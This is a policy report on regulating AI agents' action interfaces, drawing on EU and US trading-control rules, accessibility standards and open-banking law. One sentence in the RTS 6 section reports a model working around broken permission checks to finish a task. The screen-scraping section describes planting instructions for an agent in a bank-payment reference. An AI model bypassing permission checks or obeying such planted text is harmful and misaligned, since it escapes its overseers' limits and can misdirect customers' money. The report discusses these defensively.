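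High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that meets three conditions. The firm must use infrastructure that minimises delay, such as a server in or near the exchange's data centre or a high-speed direct connection. Its system must initiate, generate, route or execute individual orders without human intervention. It must send an average of at least two messages a second about any single financial instrument on a trading venue, or at least four a second about all instruments there combined. Messages include orders, quotes and cancellations, but only those for the firm's own trading in liquid instruments count. Over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, two messages a second add up to 61,200.

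Whether a customer has direct electronic access depends on how they connect to the exchange. Each member of an exchange has a trading code that identifies its orders. A member provides direct electronic access when it lets a customer use that code to send orders straight to the exchange, whether or not the orders pass through the member's own computers. Ordinary online brokerage doesn't count if the customer can't control the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market.

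This boundary can be hard to apply. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, offers firms flowcharts on it (FIA, 2022). Separate pages cover algorithms that a broker provides and customers who pass their access on to affiliates or their own clients.

### Three traders

Suppose a trading firm keeps its servers in an exchange's data centre, sends fifty automated messages a second about one liquid share for its own account, and uses a bank's trading code. A fund manager types every detail of her orders into a screen that the same bank connects directly to the exchange. The bakery's owner asks her agent to invest €20,000 of spare cash. The agent logs in to an online broker's web page, picks a share, enters a price and quantity, and clicks to buy.

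| Trader | Algorithmic trading | High-frequency trading | Direct electronic access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm with servers at the exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fund manager at a directly connected screen | No | No | Probably |
| Agent on a broker's web page | Yes | No | Normally no |

The agent's trades are algorithmic even if the owner approves each one. If the agent only recommends 200 shares at €31 and the owner types in those numbers herself, the trade probably isn't algorithmic. Yet she may give the order no more thought than she would before clicking "Approve".

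Switching the agent from the broker's web page to the broker's API wouldn't normally change anything in the table, because the broker would still pass the order to the exchange. The access test therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent uses a screen or an API. The fund manager can have direct access through a screen, while a program that calls an ordinary broker's API usually doesn't have it.

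The agent is trading algorithmically, but its owner doesn't owe the duties in Article 17 of MiFID II, which bind investment firms and members of trading venues. ESMA considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading when it executes an order initiated by another market participant's algorithm. Taken literally, this could make the broker responsible for an agent it has never tested and may not be able to tell from a human customer. The law firm CMS's commentary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, says it is unclear how this would work in practice and suggests that ESMA may have meant only outsourced trading.

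### What the duties require

Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, trading limits and plans for breakdowns, and to notify regulators of their algorithmic trading. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6.

Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm then introduces the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits, such as on the number of instruments it trades and the size of its orders. Once a year, the firm assesses its own compliance and tests whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

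Before each order leaves, the firm has to block it if it is priced too far from the market or exceeds a maximum value or quantity. The firm must also block excessive numbers of messages and limit how many times a strategy can execute repeatedly before it is switched off and a person has to switch it back on.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which give a warning that the trader can dismiss. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and according to ESMA, traders must not be able to get around them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. The same precaution would be useful with AI agents, since Anthropic has seen a model work around broken permission checks to finish a task.

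Staff must monitor trading in real time, and the monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. Firms also need a kill switch, which the European Commission defines as the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all venues. It can't reverse completed trades. To cancel only some orders, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order.

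High-frequency firms have extra duties. They need authorisation even if they trade only with their own money, and they have to keep a time-sequenced record of every order, including cancellations, for five years. A firm that sends 1.9 messages a second instead of two may avoid these extra duties, but it still has to test its algorithms and limit its orders. An error at the threshold therefore does much less harm than it would if the message rate decided whether any duty applied.

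A firm that provides direct electronic access must vet its customers and apply its own controls to their orders, separate from any the customers use. ESMA says only the provider may change its controls. If the customer isn't an investment firm under MiFID II, the provider alone is responsible for the customer's compliance.

### The evidence on counting messages

MiFID II also requires exchanges to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. Some exchanges had already tried charging firms that sent many orders for each trade, which let economists study message counts as a proxy for harmful trading.

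The Italian stock exchange introduced such a charge in April 2012. *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared Italian shares before and after the change, using shares from other European markets as a control group. In Italy, the quantity of shares on offer near the best prices collapsed and trades moved prices more, while the control group showed no such changes. A likely reason is that firms that offer to buy and sell all day must keep cancelling and replacing their quotes as prices move. The charge made this useful activity more expensive, as well as any abuse.

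Oslo's exchange introduced a charge later that year for firms with more than 70 orders per trade, but it didn't count orders that stayed in place for over a second or changes that improved an offer. In *Throttling Hyperactive Robots*, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) found that the charge had little effect on market quality, and they attributed this to its design. Oslo and Milan are different markets, so the design may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the two studies suggest that rules based on a crude count of messages can do real damage, and that lawmakers can avoid much of it by excluding messages that help other traders.

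Neither study tested MiFID II's threshold of two messages a second, which imposes extra duties rather than a fee per message. The studies also can't show whether AI agents are safer when they use screens or APIs. An agent that sends one disastrous order would pass any test based on message rates.

### Duties on the broker at the gateway

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a simpler approach in 2010 with its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice traders called "naked access". The rule made brokers responsible for every order sent through their access, whether for a customer or for their own account.

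The broker's controls must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, fall outside set limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these systems, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks. The broker reviews them every year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply.

This is a gateway duty, meaning that it binds whoever controls a point that actions have to pass through. If the bakery's owner used an American broker, that broker would have to check her agent's order, but would not need to know whether an agent, a fixed script or the owner had filled in the form. The broker knows the customer's credit limit and the size of the order, and it can refuse to send the order on.

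A gatekeeper can also fail, as the trading firm Knight Capital did on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated that function, so customer orders switched it back on. Knight had also moved the part of the program that would have signalled to the function that an order was complete.

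The server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades involving over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too.

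The SEC found that Knight had no control at the point where orders left its router to compare them with incoming orders. One account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could stop trading. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule. The case shows that a gateway duty needs enforcement and that the placement of a control matters, since a check on incoming customer orders would have found nothing wrong.

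Human traders need these controls as well. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest reached a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up that contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024.

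A law that limited only software could have missed the trader's mistake in the form, although it would have covered the algorithm that followed. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped it however it arrived. The warnings are also a reason not to rely heavily on confirmation pages as a safeguard for agents that control screens. ESMA now expects firms to have controls against mistaken orders even if they don't trade algorithmically, and encourages them to consider the specific controls in RTS 6. ESMA notes that professional trading without algorithms has become an exception, which also makes the use of algorithms a less useful test for deciding which firms the rules should cover.

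Gateway duties could work for other agents wherever one accountable business can inspect and refuse an action. A bank could enforce the bakery's payment limit on its website and in its API. But no outside business stands between a coding agent and the files on its owner's laptop, or between a robot arm and someone's hand. In those cases, the control has to be in the laptop or the robot.

### Why Regulation AT failed

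The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in November 2015. The proposal would have required algorithmic traders, their brokers and exchanges to have risk controls. It would also have required some firms that traded for themselves to register with the CFTC for the first time if they used algorithms and had direct electronic access.

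The proposal defined direct electronic access as sending an order to an exchange without routing it through a separate firm that belonged to the exchange's clearing house. Two firms could therefore have used the same algorithm and traded the same amount, yet only the one with direct access would have had to register. A firm might have avoided registration by changing its route.

In a revised proposal a year later, the CFTC widened the definition to cover almost all electronic orders. It also added a volume test, which a firm would meet by trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. Volume would then have mostly determined who had to register. Volume was probably a better proxy than access route for a firm's capacity to disrupt the market, though a small firm can also send a huge order by mistake.

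Source code caused a bigger dispute. The original proposal would have required traders to keep their code and let officials inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms considered the code among their most valuable secrets and feared leaks. The revised proposal allowed access only if the commissioners authorised it, but this didn't satisfy opponents. Firms also objected to the cost of detailed new controls when many firms, and the exchanges, already had their own.

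Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had strongly opposed the source code provisions, became the CFTC's acting chairman in January 2017. The CFTC never adopted Regulation AT and withdrew it in June 2020. Its failure is only modest evidence against triggers based on access, because the fight over source code and the change of leadership might have defeated the proposal even with a perfect definition.

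In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three principles for exchanges instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading. They must also subject all electronic orders to pre-trade controls and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The principles don't require registration or distinguish between algorithms and people, or between direct and indirect access.

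The CFTC moved the main duty to another gateway, the exchange, because every order has to reach it. It also gave exchanges a lot of discretion over which controls are sufficient. An exchange earns fees from the traders it has to restrain, so the CFTC still needs to check whether the exchange has set its limits too loosely.

### AI agents in the markets

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but ESMA's briefing explains how existing duties apply to it. Firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Because compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how a firm's algorithms work, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable.

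ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine learning component or replacing an outside provider. It warns that many small changes can add up to a material one. A firm whose agent runs on another company's language model would therefore have good reason to retest the agent when the developer replaces the model, even if the agent's interface and limits stay the same. The EU's AI Act currently adds little because it doesn't class algorithmic trading as high-risk, though its transparency duties apply to some systems that interact directly with people.

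American regulators haven't yet settled on an approach to trading agents. Democratic members of a House committee asked the SEC for its views on agents at retail brokerages and raised questions about brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

The agenda for the CFTC's public forum on 28 October 2026 included agents that carry out transactions for market participants. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) reports that panellists would discuss which existing requirements might apply, and that the agenda announced no regulatory decision. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a "grounded" approach that also took account of the risks.

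A broker's controls would miss some of those risks. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Suppose 50,000 small investors use agents built on the same model, and all the agents respond to a piece of news by selling the same share. Each order could be within its customer's limit, and each broker would see only its own customers' orders. The exchange would see all the orders and could pause trading in the share, whether the agents had used web pages or APIs.

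## Accessibility law: from product categories to functions and testable standards

Accessibility laws require websites, software and equipment to be usable by people with disabilities. In 2000, American regulators sorted technology into product categories and wrote separate requirements for each, much as legislators might now sort AI agents by action interface. They replaced the categories in 2017 because too many devices fit more than one.

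### Section 508 and its product categories

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as Congress amended it in 1998, applies to the technology that US federal agencies build, buy and use. Agencies must give people with disabilities access comparable to everyone else's, unless this would be an undue burden. Congress left the details to an independent agency, the Access Board.

The Access Board's *Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards* (2000) had a separate technical section for each type of product: software, websites, telecommunications, video and multimedia, desktop and portable computers, and "self contained, closed products" such as information kiosks. The Board's first draft had mixed general requirements with requirements for particular components, and readers couldn't tell which ones applied. For example, it had a rule on electronic forms under software, and people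 asked whether the rule also covered forms on web pages. The Board accepted that organizing the final version by product would cause some repetition but thought it would make the standards easier to apply.

A product had to meet every section that applied to it, so a telephone with a web browser had to meet several. Three separate sections of the text, preserved in the Access Board's *Appendix D to Part 1194* (2000), ban the use of colour alone to convey information. Other rules were missing from sections where they would have been useful. Websites and kiosks had to warn users before their time to respond ran out, but the software section had no such rule. A federal employee could therefore get a warning from a web form and none from a desktop program that did the same job. A law with a separate section for each action interface would carry the same risk, since a drafter could add a payment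 limit to the section on APIs and forget to add it to the section on screens.

Some of the web rules also named methods that developers later abandoned. One rule required text links alongside "server-side image maps", in which the website's server worked out which part of a picture the user had clicked.

The Board had allowed for some change. An agency could use a different design if it gave people with disabilities substantially equivalent or better access. For instance, a blind person who couldn't use a kiosk's screen might get the same information through a telephone handset. The standards also included general performance criteria for products they didn't specifically address.

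The Information Technology Association of America, a trade association, still objected that many of the specific rules would hold back new technology. The Board replied that purchasing officials needed to know when they had complied, because a mistake could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit.

### Why the Board switched to functions

By 2017, officials could no longer be very sure which product category a device belonged to. The Access Board's *Preamble to the Final Rule* (2017) explains that multifunction devices had "called into question the ongoing utility of the product-by-product approach". A smartphone, for example, makes calls, records video and runs software, so it has no obvious place in a list of products.

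An advisory committee had recommended the change in 2008. Its 41 members came from industry, disability groups and governments. They wanted standards specific enough to follow but feared that fixed checklists would "stifle innovation". Most commenters on the Board's drafts agreed with the new approach, and many called the revision long overdue, but the Board didn't finish it until almost nine years after the committee's recommendation.

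The revised standards still have chapters on hardware and software, but the requirements depend on a device's features. A device that offers two-way voice calls has to meet the requirements for voice calls whether its maker sells it as a phone or a computer, so nobody has to assign it to a single category. Like the smartphone, the bakery's agent could fall into several categories, because it might use a screen, an API and a program to pay one invoice.

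The Board adopted a single outside standard, version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), for websites, documents and most software. A working group had checked whether its requirements, written for web pages, made sense for non-web documents and software. Of the 38 requirements at the two levels the Board adopted, 26 worked as written and 8 worked once the group replaced terms such as "web page". The other four referred to sets of web pages, and the Board exempted non-web documents and software from them. This is good evidence that requirements based on function can apply to technology their drafters weren't writing for.

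The Board also considered letting agencies meet a specialised standard for PDF files instead of WCAG. Commenters pointed out that the PDF standard had no requirements for colour contrast or for captions on embedded videos, so the Board dropped the idea.

Functional wording helped less with real-time text, which sends each character as the user types it. Two phones can exchange real-time text only if they use compatible formats. The Board proposed naming particular formats, manufacturers urged it not to, and the final rule left that provision blank. A law that required agents to identify themselves to websites could face the same difficulty, because the agent and the website would need a common format.

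### One criterion with many techniques

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published the first version of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999 and version 2.0 in 2008. According to W3C's *How WCAG 2.0 Differs from WCAG 1.0*, the first version included examples in the guidelines themselves, mostly for HTML, the language of web pages. Version 2.0 contains "success criteria" that don't depend on a particular technology and that people or software can test. W3C moved the explanations and examples to separate documents.

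The rule on colour contrast became more precise and less tied to particular technologies. W3C's *How to Update Your Web Site from WCAG 1.0 to WCAG 2.0* describes the old requirement for "sufficient contrast" as vague. WCAG 2.0 generally requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between text and background. The ratio is (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ the brightness of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on a white page has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21 to 1. The calculation is the same for a web page, a PDF and a phone app.

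Other criteria need different methods for different technologies. Suppose the mill's checkout button is a picture of a basket. WCAG requires a text alternative that serves the same purpose, so that a screen reader can read "Check out" aloud. The developer can put those words in the image's "alt" attribute on a web page and attach them to the picture in a PDF order form. In a phone app, the developer labels the button for the phone's accessibility services, which some AI agents also use to operate apps.

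W3C calls these methods techniques. It can add one for a new technology, or withdraw one that has stopped working, without changing the criterion. Developers can use a method W3C hasn't listed, as long as the result meets the criterion.

A law on agents could follow this pattern. The criterion might be that a business must be able to stop its agent's payment before the payment becomes final. For agents that use an API, one technique could be a delay at the bank, while for agents that control a screen, one could be a pause before the last click. If agents learned to get around the pause, a regulator could replace that technique without changing the statute or the API technique.

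Readers still need the techniques to understand what a criterion requires in practice. W3C conceded in its *Summary of Issues, Revisions, and Rationales for Changes to WCAG 2.0* (2007) that the draft was more abstract in some respects because it was technology-neutral. To compensate, W3C published a quick reference that listed suitable techniques directly after each criterion.

### A disability law that never mentions websites

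The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 had no such supporting documents for the web. Title III bans discrimination by "public accommodations", which it defines by listing twelve types of business, such as restaurants and shops. The list doesn't include websites. Courts therefore had to decide whether the Act covered a business's website and, if so, what the Act required of it.

Both issues came up when Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's Pizza because he couldn't order through its website or app with his screen reader. The trial court held that the ADA applied but dismissed the case. The Justice Department had announced plans to write web rules in 2010 and had never finished them, and according to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Has No Due Process Concerns About ADA Compliance*, the court thought that holding Domino's to WCAG 2.0 would violate due process.

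The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in 2019. It held that the ADA covered the website and app because they connected customers to the goods and services of physical restaurants, and that Domino's had fair notice of its duty to serve blind customers even without a technical standard. BCLP's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision in Domino’s Website Accessibility Action* notes that the trial court could still order Domino's to follow WCAG if it found a violation. A business in this position knows that it must communicate effectively with blind customers, but it may not learn exactly what that requires until it has lost a lawsuit.

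In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighbouring states, reached a different result in *Gil v. Winn-Dixie*. A blind customer couldn't use a supermarket chain's website, which didn't sell goods directly. Harvard Law School's *Websites held not to be public accommodations* (2021) explains that the court considered the statute unambiguous. Because every place on the statute's list was physical, the court held that a website could not be a public accommodation. It also found that the site's faults didn't prevent the customer from using the shops. The court vacated the decision as moot that December, so it is no longer binding.

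The courts disagreed less about the list than these results suggest. According to *11th Circuit Says Grocery Store Website Isn't Covered by the ADA*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the Winn-Dixie majority counted the Third, Sixth and Ninth Circuits on its side and the First and Seventh against it. The Ninth Circuit also starts from physical places, but it found the link between Domino's website and its restaurants strong enough for the ADA to apply. If the bakery were in California, a blind customer who couldn't order bread online for collection would have a good case. Her case would be weaker if the faults affected only the bakery's online baking course, because the Ninth Circuit left open whether the ADA applies when a website's faults don't impede access to a physical place.

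General wording caused only part of the trouble in applying the ADA to websites, although the Act is often cited as an example of the drawbacks of such wording. The duty to serve people equally was broad enough to cover websites, but its breadth left Domino's unsure how to comply. The dispute over whether the Act applied came from a specific list of places, which Congress wrote before most businesses had websites. A law that applied only to four listed action interfaces could cause similar disputes when developers invented a fifth.

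### The Justice Department names a standard

The Justice Department finally adopted a web rule in April 2024, but only for state and local governments, which come under Title II of the ADA. The rule requires their websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, the middle of three levels. It doesn't settle the argument about private businesses in the Domino's and Winn-Dixie cases. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026), it could influence a future rule for those businesses.

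On 20 April 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department gave all public bodies another year.

| Public body | Original compliance date | Current compliance date |
|---|---|---|
| Population of 50,000 or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
| Population under 50,000, and special district governments | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) says the department had overestimated the staff and technology public bodies would have. In particular, generative AI couldn't yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. The department put the first-year cost of compliance at about $16.9 billion. Disability groups opposed any delay, pointing out that the rule had already been under consideration for 14 years. The ADA itself still requires public bodies to make their online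 services accessible, but the technical standard doesn't bind them until the new dates. The department may also propose changes to the rule's substance.

One of the department's objections is about how WCAG separates criteria from techniques. The rule adopts the fixed 2018 version of WCAG, but that version links to explanatory pages that W3C can revise. The department argues that these pages alter the requirements and "may change at any time without notice", so a public body could become liable without fair warning.

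This is a weak legal argument, because W3C's techniques are guidance and the criteria in the 2018 version don't change. The practical worry is more reasonable, because a small town with no accessibility expert may treat the techniques as the real rules and could find that W3C has withdrawn the one it used. Legislators could protect anyone who followed a technique while it was listed. The 2017 revision of Section 508 did something similar for old technology by letting agencies keep using it without upgrades if it met the 2000 standards and they didn't alter it.

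### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 directive that has applied since 28 June 2025, extends accessibility duties to many private businesses. It states its requirements as functions. For example, if people can operate a product by sight, it must also offer at least one way to operate it without sight. Websites must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are also the four principles of WCAG 2.0. The directive doesn't set a contrast ratio or mention "alt" attributes.

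Those details come from EN 301 549, a European technical standard that uses the WCAG criteria for web pages. European standards bodies first published it in 2014 for public purchasing after working closely with the Access Board, so it too sorts requirements by feature. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) describes June 2025 as the deadline for many websites and apps to conform to EN 301 549. Legally, though, businesses must meet the directive's functional requirements, and the standard is one way to do so. A business that uses another method has to show that it works.

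The directive still uses categories to decide what it covers, including computers, smartphones, cash machines, consumer banking and online shops. The mill's online shop would fall outside the directive if it sold only to businesses. The bakery's would be exempt if the bakery had fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover of no more than €2 million. A law with functional requirements must still define where it applies, but these boundaries depend on the service and its customers, which change less often than the software.

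### What a million home pages can reveal

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs an automated checker on the home pages of a million popular websites every year. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the checker found WCAG failures on 95.9% of them in 2026, compared with 94.8% in 2025 and 97.8% in 2019. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in a year.

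Part of the increase came from larger pages. The average home page had 1,257 elements, such as images, buttons and links, in 2025 and 1,437 in 2026. The share of elements with an error therefore fell slightly, from about 4.1% to 3.9%, but a blind visitor still meets more barriers on each page.

Six types of error account for 96% of the errors the checker detects, and they have been the same six since the survey began. The most common is low-contrast text, which appears on 84% of home pages according to GPSJ's *Government websites lead on accessibility, but widespread issues remain* (2026). It is hard to blame this on abstract drafting, because the criterion sets a minimum contrast ratio and free tools can calculate whether a page meets it. A precise, testable requirement is therefore not enough to make people comply.

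Automated checkers find failures that software can test, such as a picture with no description, but they can't reliably assess whether a description is any good. HTTP Archive cites a comparison in which every popular tool detected fewer than half of the errors. The survey therefore mostly counts breaches of the most precise criteria, and it doesn't show that vaguer requirements work just as well.

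The survey doesn't allow a comparison of neutral guidelines with technology-specific ones either. It began in 2019, eleven years after WCAG 2.0 came out, so it has no figures from when developers followed version 1.0. Many of the million sites also have no legal duty to follow WCAG. The rise in errors after the European Accessibility Act came into force is weak evidence about the Act's effect, because the Act covers only some of the sites.

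Government sites do better than most, with an average of 42.4 errors per page in 2026. GPSJ attributes this to stronger governance, testing and accountability. Legal duties may well have helped, but the year before, WebAIM (2025) found almost the same average for personal finance sites (37.7) as for government sites (37.2), even though the public-sector rules don't cover private finance companies.

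The Justice Department's new compliance dates could provide better evidence. From April 2027, an American town of 51,000 people will have to meet WCAG 2.1, while a town of 49,000 will have another year. If the larger towns' websites improve faster during that year, the most likely reason will be the named standard and its deadline.

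## Bank account access: when law chose between APIs and screen scraping

Banking regulators had to decide whether another company's software could log in to a bank's website and use it for a customer, or whether it had to use an API. This is the closest precedent for a law on agents' action interfaces, because regulators were choosing between the same two interfaces that agents can use, and the software could move money. The European Union first let each bank choose and is now close to requiring APIs. The United States adopted an API rule in 2024, but a court has put it on hold.

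### How screen scraping works

Suppose the bakery's owner signs up for an accounting service that tracks her bank balance and pays her suppliers. She types her bank username and password into the service's website. The service's software enters them on the bank's login page and, if the bank texts her a one-time code, asks her for it. The bank then opens a session as if she had logged in herself. The software copies the balance and recent transactions from the page. To pay the mill, it fills in and submits the payment form. The service may keep her password so that it can log in every night.

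The owner gets used to typing her bank password into other companies' websites, which makes her easier to defraud. A thief who breaks into one of these services may find thousands of working passwords. Like any agent that uses her login, the service gets her full access, perhaps including her savings and mortgage, and the bank's records may show only that someone logged in as her. She also can't cut off one service without changing her password, which cuts off every other service that uses it.

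Older scrapers often broke when a bank redesigned its pages, because they looked for the balance in a fixed place. An AI agent copes better with a redesign, but text on the page can mislead it. Anyone who knows the account number could send one cent and put instructions for the agent in the payment reference. An API would normally pass on the same reference, so the agent would still read the instructions, though a token with narrow permissions would limit the damage if it followed them.

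Screen scraping does have one great advantage for a new company, which is that it doesn't need the bank's cooperation.

### The bank's choice under PSD2

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, gave customers the right to let outside companies read their online payment accounts or start payments from them, which the industry calls open banking. A company that offers these services needs authorisation or registration from a financial regulator, whether its software uses an API or screen scraping. The interface therefore affects only how the company and the bank comply with PSD2, not whether the directive covers them.

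The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), most of which has applied since September 2019, requires every bank with online payment accounts to offer at least one interface on which outside companies can identify themselves (Article 30). Under Article 31, the bank can build a "dedicated interface", in practice an API, or let the companies use the interface it already offers its customers. The Commission justified this choice as a way to ensure "technology and business-model neutrality". The rule is neutral only towards banks, because outside companies have to use whichever interface the bank picks.

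On either interface, the company identifies itself with a qualified certificate under eIDAS. The certificate contains the company's authorisation number and its role, such as reading accounts or starting payments. A bank can therefore know which company is operating a customer's pages. A law on AI agents could likewise require them to identify themselves while still letting them use the screen interface.

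Identification doesn't limit what the company can see, however. PSD2 forbids the company to use or store more data than its service needs, but the customer's pages still display the rest, which an API can leave out.

Article 32 requires a bank that builds an API to give it the same availability, performance and support as its own website, and to publish quarterly statistics on both. If the website works 99.9% of the time and the API 99%, the bank breaks the rule, because over 90 days the website is down for about two hours and the API for almost 22. A parity requirement of this kind automatically becomes stricter as a bank improves its website, but it also lets a bank with a poor website run an equally poor API.

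If the API breaks down or performs worse than the website, Article 33 lets outside companies use the customer's pages until the bank has fixed the API. Regulators may presume a breakdown after five consecutive requests have each gone 30 seconds without a reply. A company using the pages must still identify itself. It must also log the data it accesses and, if a regulator asks, justify its use of the pages.

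The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the technical rules, opposed the fallback, partly because banks would have to pay for two channels. As a compromise, the final text requires national regulators to exempt a bank from the fallback if its API meets the parity requirement and creates no obstacles, outside companies are satisfied with the API's design and testing and have used it widely for at least three months, and the bank has fixed any problems without undue delay.

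The exemption can leave customers without a working service for more than two months. A regulator revokes it only after the API has fallen short for more than two consecutive weeks, and the bank then has up to two months to open the fallback. If an exempt bank's API failed on 1 March, outside companies might be unable to access accounts until mid-May. The EBA's *Revocation of ASPSP's Exemption from the Contingency Mechanism*, a question submitted to the authority in 2024, describes a case in which customers can't start payments through an exempt bank's API for over two weeks.

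### What the evidence shows about the APIs

According to the agreed text of the Payment Services Regulation, the EU's planned successor to these rules, a review found that outside companies still face "many unjustified obstacles", even though Article 32 already bans them (Council of the EU, 2026). *PSD3 and PSR Published*, by the law firm Matheson, also lists uneven open banking performance among the persistent problems under PSD2.

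The new Regulation lists practices that count as obstacles, drawing on the EBA's earlier work. Banks may not make customers type their account number into the bank's site, limit payments to payees the customer has already saved, or ask for more authentication than they would on their own website. The list is a reasonable guide to what outside companies have complained about, but those companies profit from easier access, and the list doesn't show how common each practice was.

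Availability figures would not show most of these practices. An API could answer every request on time while the bank's extra confirmation page made half the customers give up. Regulators may also find parity hard to check. The EBA's *Supervisory obligations of NCAs under Article 32(2)* records a request for guidance on how regulators should monitor and stress-test APIs.

According to the Council of the EU text, a "data gap" prevents anyone from effectively measuring how many people use open banking in the EU. Legislators are therefore replacing the bank's choice with an API requirement without good figures on how well either option worked.

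It is also hard to say whether APIs have reduced fraud. The 2018 rules make payment firms monitor fraud rates by type of payment and by whether the customer went through strong authentication, but those rates don't separate payments made through an API from payments made through a customer's online banking pages.

Strong authentication protects customers on both interfaces. It requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, and for online payments it produces a code that works only for a particular amount and payee. If a planted instruction made the bakery's agent replace the mill's account number, the owner could notice the wrong payee before she approved the payment. Some payments are exempt, including small ones and those to payees she has marked as trusted.

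### The new EU regulation

The Payment Services Regulation ends the bank's free choice of interface.

| | Rules since 2019 | New Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank must offer | An API or access to the customer's pages | At least one API, unless a regulator exempts the bank |
| What outside companies may use | Whichever interface the bank offers | The API, with narrow exceptions |
| If the API fails | The customer's pages, unless the bank is exempt | No right to use the customer's pages |
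| Notice of technical changes | Three months | Two months |
| Ban on obstacles | Four examples | Twelve examples |

The Regulation's preamble says that screen scraping should "never be performed", but it uses the term only for access without proper identification, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Article 45 also rules out most scraping by companies that do identify themselves, because it requires them to use only the API. They can use "another safe and efficient interface" as an exception, but according to the preamble they need the bank's permission. Companies used to have a right to access the customer's pages during an outage at any bank without an exemption, but they will now need the bank's permission.

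A regulator can let some banks, such as very small ones, open their customer interface instead of building a separate one. According to the preamble, though, that interface should already be an API, like those some business customers' software uses to connect directly to the bank, so an ordinary website wouldn't qualify.

In return, banks get more duties. The API has to respond at least as fast as the customer's own interface. It must support single payments, standing orders, payments scheduled for a future date and payments to several recipients. A bank can refuse access only for documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent use, and has to report each refusal to its regulator. It can't demand a contract for the basic service, which in practice prevents it from charging. If the API goes down, the bank must restore it within a time based on standards the EBA will write.

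Customers also get a dashboard on the bank's website that shows which companies have continuing access, for what purpose and for how long. The bakery's owner could use it to cut off the accounting service without disconnecting her other services, which she can't do when they all log in with her password.

The timetable has slipped. In April, Clifford Chance (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026) expected publication by early summer, but the Council adopted its position only on 29 October, by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). In early November, the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading before the Regulation could be signed and published. The Regulation will take effect in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*), so the API requirement is unlikely to bind banks before mid-2028.

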